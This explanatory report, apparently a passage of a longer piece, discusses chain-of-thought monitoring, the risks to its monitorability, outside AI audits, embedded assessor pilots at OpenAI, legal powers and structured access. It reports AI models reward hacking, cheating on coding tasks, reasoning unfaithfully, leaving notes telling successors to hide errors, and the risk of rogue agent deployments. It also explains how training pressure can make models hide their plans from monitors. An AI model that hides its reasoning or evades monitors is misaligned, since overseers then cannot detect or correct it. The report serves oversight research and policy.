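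Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of a million sessions, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these cases but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless sessions. The monitor will raise about 10,000 alerts, of which 90 are real. That would overwhelm a small team of reviewers. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms matter less when the system can easily discard a suspicious response and have the model try again.

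Chains of thought also help people investigate incidents. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that chains of thought gave OpenAI and outside evaluators one of their only ways to reconstruct July's attack on Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*).

### Legible and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A model might see a hint in its prompt, adopt the hinted answer and write a clear derivation that never mentions the hint. This derivation would be legible but unfaithful, and would mislead a reader more than gibberish would. Researchers can look for unfaithful reasoning by altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the answer may not have depended on the written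 reasoning.

Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can tell what a model is doing, and why, from the model's reasoning and actions. It does not require complete faithfulness, because a chain of thought can leave out most of the computation and still mention a plan to cheat. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the two properties in its title.

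Monitorability also depends on the task and the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a set of tests in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it. It also cites a study in which reasoning text helped a reader predict whether an answer was correct, but how much it helped varied substantially with the reader's ability and access to the original prompt. A company's good results with its best monitor therefore don't show that a regulator with a weaker one would do as well.

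### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, run in 24 test environments. In some, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can identify what changed the model's behaviour. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical question that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to tell which one the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict outcomes that researchers can check independently, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

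The scoring must not reward a monitor for flagging everything. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these evaluations, therefore introduce a metric that combines both kinds of accuracy:

g-mean² = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases left unflagged)

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. The monitor in the example above would score 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, even though fewer than one in 100 of its alerts were real. A high score therefore does not show that a monitor will be practical when misbehaviour is rare.

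OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and that in almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions and outputs alone. An exception was one test of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of good judgement, where monitorability was very low. The researchers also varied the models, the monitors and the amount of reasoning.

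| What the researchers varied | Effect on monitorability |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning by the model | Increased |
| More reinforcement learning, in two frontier training runs | Increased early on, then changed little |
| A larger model, at equal capability | Generally decreased |
| A stronger monitor, or one that reasons for longer | Generally increased |
| Follow-up questions about what the model did | Increased, most of all after brief reasoning |

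The reinforcement-learning result is reassuring, but it is an average and comes from only two runs. On some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their chains of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. The follow-up questions helped mainly because the monitor could read the model's new reasoning. They helped less when the monitor could see only the model's reply.

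In April 2026, OpenAI released datasets and code from this work so that other developers could report comparable results, although some evaluations rely on private or restricted data. OpenAI also added results from the full set of tests to its system cards for models from o3 to GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

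Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, improvements in pre-training have made models much more capable without written reasoning. This weakens the argument from necessity, because models may no longer need written reasoning for tasks that once required it.

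### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Penalising a model during training when a monitor finds it planning to cheat can teach it to hide the plan. Suppose the training software awards one point for passing a test and deducts one if the monitor flags the reasoning. A model that passes by cheating scores 0 if it writes about the cheating and 1 if it doesn't. An honest solution also scores 1, so if it is harder to find, training may favour the hidden cheat. Baker and colleagues found that strong pressure of this kind made the reasoning misleading. The developer would see fewer alerts and might conclude that the model had improved.

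OpenAI's stated practice is not to supervise the reasoning process. The automated graders that score a model during reinforcement learning are supposed to judge its answers and actions without seeing its chain of thought. Pachocki writes that the company has "strived to maintain" this rule. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. The main aim was to avoid later pressure to clean up the text, so that OpenAI's staff could still read the model's reasoning. A secondary aim was to stop rivals from training their own models on it.

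A developer can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. Training a model's answers to look good may change how its reasoning looks, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues warn that even without such pressure, much more reinforcement learning could cause models to drift away from readable English, because a reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the reasoning is readable.

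They do not want developers to rule out supervising the reasoning altogether. If supervision made a model's behaviour dramatically safer but slightly reduced monitorability, a developer might reasonably accept the loss. But a model trained this way could also look safer than it was, so the developer would need evidence of its safety from outside its chain of thought.

### Reasoning without words

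Some newer designs let a model reason for longer without writing anything. In a looped transformer, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model produces a token. If a 100-layer model runs a 20-layer block ten times instead of once, the longest sequence of steps between tokens rises from about 100 to 280. People cannot read the intermediate results, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese".

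Kahn reports that OpenAI used this method in part of Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if an earlier report of this was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Pachocki and several colleagues replied that they had limited the looping so that the reasoning remained legible, and Pachocki said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the experts who objected were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, which might lead other companies to use more looping until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

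Studies have found that looped transformers can match the performance of standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, according to Kahn. A company might hesitate to give up savings that large while its competitors use the method, though the figures may not hold for frontier models.

### What perplexity shows about legibility

The log-perplexity scores that OpenAI published in November 2026 measure how well its models predict text. For a passage of *N* tokens, take the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct token and average the negative logarithms:

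log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A later OpenAI model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to resolve open problems in mathematics, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

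These figures describe a model after pre-training, before reinforcement learning has taught it to reason at length, so they don't measure whether anyone can read its reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, as thezvi noted, but GPT-5.2 can write long chains of thought that GPT-4 was never trained to produce. A monitor can therefore have much more reasoning to read from one model than from another with the same perplexity.

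A sharp fall in perplexity may still be an indirect sign that a model has become harder to monitor. If better pre-training lets models do more without writing anything down, as Pachocki believes, such a fall is a reason to test monitorability again. OpenAI has published both measurements for at least one model, GPT-5.2. With data on enough models, researchers could check whether perplexity and monitorability fall together, though they would have to separate the effect of pre-training from simultaneous changes in reinforcement learning and architecture.

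Pachocki suggests that developers should not cross the proposed perplexity limits until they reach a milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects existing methods of auditing models to degrade further, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027*. Microsoft has since reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test data and method of dividing text into tokens, so companies can compare scores if they use the same data and method. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

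### Whether a rule could keep reasoning readable

Developers choose whether to reward a model's reasoning text and how much computation the model can do between written tokens. Some of the opacity that seems intrinsic to models therefore results from decisions that a law or an industry standard could address, although no law can make developers provide an explanation that nobody has. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Such a standard might bar graders from seeing the chain of thought, cap the number of sequential steps between tokens, or require developers to publish monitorability scores.

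OpenAI trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied a hundredfold, then compared how easy they were to monitor at equal levels of capability. It found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model was easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but it used more computing power for each answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once and tested capability mainly in mathematics, science and coding, so the tax could be higher elsewhere. The smaller model might also take longer to answer.

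A company might accept that drawback in an agent that manages a power grid but not in a chatbot that suggests recipes. Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh a model's monitorability, along with its capabilities and tendency to misbehave, when they decide whether to train or release it. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

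Compliance would be hard to check from outside. A cap on the steps between tokens would be the easiest to enforce, because an inspector could count them from the model's design. A ban on rewarding the reasoning would be harder to enforce, since a clean chain of thought could come from a well-behaved model or from one that the developer had trained to look well-behaved. The inspector would need the training code and records of what the graders saw. The rule would also have to specify whether messages between AI agents count as reasoning, which nobody may grade, or as actions, which developers often have to grade.

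Published scores would be easier to compare, but they would give companies a target to train towards. To reproduce the scores, an outsider would need the full chain of thought, which OpenAI hides from its customers. Korbak and colleagues warn that making the text public could tempt a company embarrassed by its model's reasoning to train that reasoning to look safe. Giving inspectors confidential access would avoid much of that pressure.

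A developer would need still more evidence to base a safety case on its monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says the developer would have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and either keep that text monitorable or train another model to translate it. The translator could make the same kind of plausible errors as the autoencoders that describe activations in sentences. The paper concludes that robust safety cases of this kind will require significant technical advances.

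One attempt to check such claims from inside a company began in November 2026. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, agreed to assess whether OpenAI's training had encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. thezvi reports that OpenAI will give Apollo access to training data, records of training changes, and monitoring systems. An inspector would need this kind of access to find out whether a developer had rewarded the reasoning text.

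## Outside auditors: levels of assurance, company pilots and legal powers

Developers run most tests and internal analyses of frontier models themselves. Regulators, insurers and customers cannot see that work, so they may depend on an outside auditor to check it. The auditor usually gets the confidential material it needs from the company under audit, so it also has to take some things on trust.

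### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show how much an auditor relied on the company's own statements. Lead author Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
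|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, over a limited period | Much of what the company says | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | Not yet feasible |

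Suppose a company claims that a monitoring system covers every internal use of its newest model. At the first level, an auditor might test the system on sample transcripts and accept the company's statement that it is switched on everywhere. At the second, the auditor might check that statement against deployment records and interview the engineers who run the system. The company could still have left a deployment out of the records, and an auditor at the highest level would need to be able to detect the omission.

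Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for every frontier developer, meaning any company whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors already know how to work at this level. For the few companies closest to the state of the art, the paper sets AAL-2 as the near-term goal. An audit of one product would miss much of the risk at these companies, because they use powerful models internally before releasing them and hold weights that others want to steal. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the company's computing hardware, security and decision-making as well as its models.

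The two highest levels are out of reach partly because auditors have no reliable way to confirm that a company's records are complete and genuine. According to Reuters, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. They might not have noticed a careful forgery.

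Auditors also struggle with the quantity of material. The same investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). An auditor who trusts such summaries has replaced some trust in the company with trust in another opaque system.

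### Why an audit result expires

An audit describes a system at a particular time. The developer may then retrain the model, change its instructions, connect it to new tools or replace a filter. Users may also start using it for different tasks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on many kinds of request, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI had therefore examined safeguards that OpenAI no longer used, and the public had to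 rely on OpenAI's claims about the new ones.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An auditor might write that a result applies only to one version of a model, running with a named monitor and without internet access. Replacing the monitor would then void the result, even if the new one were probably better.

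Because some aspects of a company and its models change faster than others, auditors could examine management and safety culture in depth periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for daily changes in the model's behaviour. However, someone has to tell the auditor when a change has occurred, and if the company decides which changes to report, the auditor is again relying on its word.

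### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to a company-wide audit than earlier outside tests had. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own evaluations and the results of an embedded team's tests of safeguards at Anthropic.

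METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive determined efforts to shut it down.

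The companies had no right to approve the public report, although earlier agreements had often required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. But any company could leave the exercise without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed that they had done so only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

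METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

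On the AAL scale, the exercise had some of the breadth of the second level, but it relied heavily on what the companies chose to supply. Its findings also aged quickly. METR published on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended on 16 March, and a capability that doubles every four months grows by about 44 per cent in that time. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

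### From company approval to editorial control

Outside testers had worked under tighter restrictions a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also treated their own terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A tester who thought the conditions had weakened an evaluation could therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to explain how.

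Even under these terms, assessors could improve OpenAI's work. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them on harmful material to estimate the worst that someone else might do with them. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise its methods and results. It changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. The assessors still relied on OpenAI's own experiments.

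In September 2026 several company leaders promised much deeper access. Anthropic pledged to let embedded assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

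Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside testers want to work on site. They used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using it internally for months, and an unsafe model could already have interfered with the training of its successor. Testing the finished model also reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover every use or how its staff respond to an alarm.

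Negotiations over the details were difficult. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the assessors at work, and another would have barred assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

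Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them until they have a working relationship. Anthropic could therefore block reports by new firms, which would be the least likely to be seen as too close to the company. It named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in October it was still settling what evaluators could see and how they would report.

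OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and assessors could disclose any major redactions. This is an improvement on its 2025 contracts, but a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a training method may be valuable to a competitor and may also have taught the model to hide its mistakes.

### OpenAI's four pilots

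On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements differ a good deal in length, subject and independence.

Apollo is asking the broadest questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

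Apollo can query versions of a model saved partway through training and read records of reinforcement learning, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. This lets Apollo investigate whether training rewarded subversion, as well as whether the finished model shows it. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

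OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If it didn't, and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

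Apollo will publish two reports, the first on training and the second on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affected its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Readers may still have to accept Apollo's judgement about what the missing evidence showed.

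Transluce has less time and a narrower task. It will spend six weeks from early December examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what it can access: a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, selected tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

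Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because a company's most capable model may be one that it uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so it could act on a problem that the public is not allowed to know about. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. A second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027 and is to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

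METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, looking for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, sample saved versions of the model and read monitoring records. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that this study is narrower. In October METR had said that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. thezvi reports that the two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a broader study of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.

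Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it resembles consultancy more than an audit, since Goodfire will help to improve the systems it examines. Its researchers will use their interpretability tools to monitor training runs, find faults and improve the models' alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

None of the four pilots reaches AAL-2 on its published terms. Apollo and METR will see more non-public evidence than a typical outside tester, but each will look at a limited part of the company. A company-wide audit would normally start by checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments, but thezvi points out that nobody has that task for OpenAI.

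### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics objected that the pilots fall short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes her view that employees help assessors find their blind spots. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage anyone who wants to report a problem discreetly.

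OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most important for judging key safety claims. Both sides may be right about the facts, because an assessor can see a great deal about one training run and still have far less freedom than an employee, who can informally ask a colleague about a rumour.

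Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what assessors can investigate. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was more favourable, and considered the projects reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

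OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October made the dispute more bitter. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were the lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety.

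The researchers focus on how OpenAI has acted on its pledge. Balesni says auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He says he asked colleagues why, since Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

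The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may also have retreated from its pledge. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with assessors, whose access now depends partly on interviews. In September, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings.

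### What the law lets an auditor examine

A company can end or narrow a voluntary arrangement, whereas a law can give an inspector the right to enter. It matters whether each law specifies what the inspector may see, and whether anyone has a method for making the assessment it requires.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a software connection or other technical means. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the rules for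 these models.

Checking compliance can often be straightforward. An inspector can compare a provider's technical documentation with its training records, or find out whether the provider ran the tests it described. Systemic risk is much harder to assess. The Commission can demand better access than most outside testers get, but it will face the same limits on what tests and internal analyses can establish, and source code will help least.

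Illinois SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A published framework gives an auditor specific claims to check. For instance, if a company promises to test a model before internal use, the auditor can check its records for the date of the test. Nobody has an equally good method for judging whether the promised safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

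Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. One, SB 813, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers or their models. Certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection would create a strong incentive to seek an audit, but it would make it harder for victims to win compensation if the certificate was mistaken. Certifiers would also have to judge models for which nobody can yet give a numerical guarantee of safety.

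AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Existing methods are adequate for this, since an official can check an auditor's qualifications and financial interests, and review complaints, without understanding a neural network. But registration does not give an auditor access to a company or establish that the auditor's tests work.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and several AI executives signed in late September, lists independent evaluation as one of its four measures. According to Reuters, the document is one page long and does not specify how companies should conduct these reviews. It sets no requirements for access, so almost any outside review could satisfy it. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI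 has presented its pilots as part of its commitments under the accord.

Courts can also obtain confidential evidence. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a defendant to produce internal documents and its staff to testify under oath, which none of the four pilots can do. But litigation is slow, usually starts after the harm, and concerns past conduct more than the likely behaviour of the next model.

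Government evaluators without legal powers depend on the companies much as private evaluators do. After AISI found the flaw in GPT-5.5, nothing obliged OpenAI to wait for the institute to test the correction. Transformer accepts that the corrected model may have been safe to release, but objects that the company made the decision alone.

### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some decline, including Transluce, which is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. Declining payment removes one reason to please the company, but an assessor may still want to be invited back.

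METR and Redwood described that pressure after the Hugging Face investigation. They said they were concerned about deterring companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said the redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

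Commercial ties can also make an assessor less independent. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

A company that can choose its auditor may also shop for a favourable one. Suppose each auditor has a 40 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, and their errors are independent. If a company hires one auditor, the chance of a mistaken clean report is 40 per cent. If it hires three in private and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one missed the fault is

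1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 per cent.

The public would see one competent-looking audit and not know about the other two. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction.

One proposal is for governments to back a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Government buyers could require audits before they purchase AI systems, so a company that refused would lose business. The proposal has its own conflict of interest, since its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work and influence from a larger auditing industry.

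Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A public body could, for example, collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign the auditors itself. Companies could then no longer choose their auditors or threaten to deny them the next contract. But they could still withhold information unless the public body also had the power to demand it.

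## Controlling who can use a model

A developer that suspects its model is dangerous can limit who uses it and what they use it for, without waiting for an audit. Companies already do this with their most capable models. Limiting use requires much less understanding of a model than auditing it does.

### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, as it explains in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It published four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse during this staged release, which ended with the full model of 1.5 billion weights.

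In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) classifies this as selective disclosure, in which a developer chooses what information to publish. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at useful tasks as well as harmful ones, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it or pass it on. Shevlane argues that no level of disclosure permits only good uses of a model. For instance, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published it without the final code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

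A model is both a file and a tool. Under Shevlane's alternative, structured access, the developer keeps the file and people use the tool through a controlled service. The developer sets rules about who may use the model and for what. The developer also has to stop users from retraining or copying the model, because either would let them ignore the rules.

Suppose a developer does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses. It could remove medical text from the training data, but it would have to predict how this would change the model's other abilities. Shevlane suggests it could instead vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis, which requires no knowledge of the weights.

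### The layers of control

OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and sorted proposed uses into three groups. It generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, prohibited uses such as spam, and judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

| Layer | What it does | What the developer needs to know |
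|---|---|---|
| Weights kept on the developer's servers | Stops users from copying or retraining the model | Whether anyone has broken in |
| Identity checks | Tie an account to a real person or organisation | Who the applicant is |
| Tiers of users | Give some users abilities that others lack | Who needs an ability and is unlikely to misuse it |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Block or redirect requests and answers that look harmful | What harmful requests and answers look like |
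| Rate limits | Cap how much one account can ask | How much an ordinary user needs |
| Withdrawal of access | Removes an account, an ability or the whole model | That something has gone wrong |

A developer can run every layer of these controls without explaining how the model produces an answer. Some of OpenAI's newer classifiers use the model's activations, much as a probe does, but OpenAI only has to know that a certain pattern in them tends to accompany misuse.

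The developer has to decide which abilities to restrict, preferably before release. A classifier that detects cyberattacks offers no protection against a danger nobody has considered. Shevlane points out that a developer that hosts its model can withdraw an ability that later turns out to be unsafe. This reduces the need for foresight, as long as someone notices the first misuse and it is not catastrophic.

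### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after tests in which the model turned previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser into a working attack. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and added classifiers to catch what the model doesn't refuse. It also checks usage records for abuse. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

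At first only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the most advanced cyber functions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge how well it chose them.

OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. The programme has two tiers, Blue for everyday defensive work and Red for advanced security testing. At the end of November, OpenAI listed these terms for some of its models:

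| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

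Almost three months after the release, Blue approval alone still left Astra's standard safeguards in place. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and cannot resell their access. OpenAI also relies on account security, monitoring and legal declarations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI can check a company's identity much more easily than whether it has permission to attack a particular computer.

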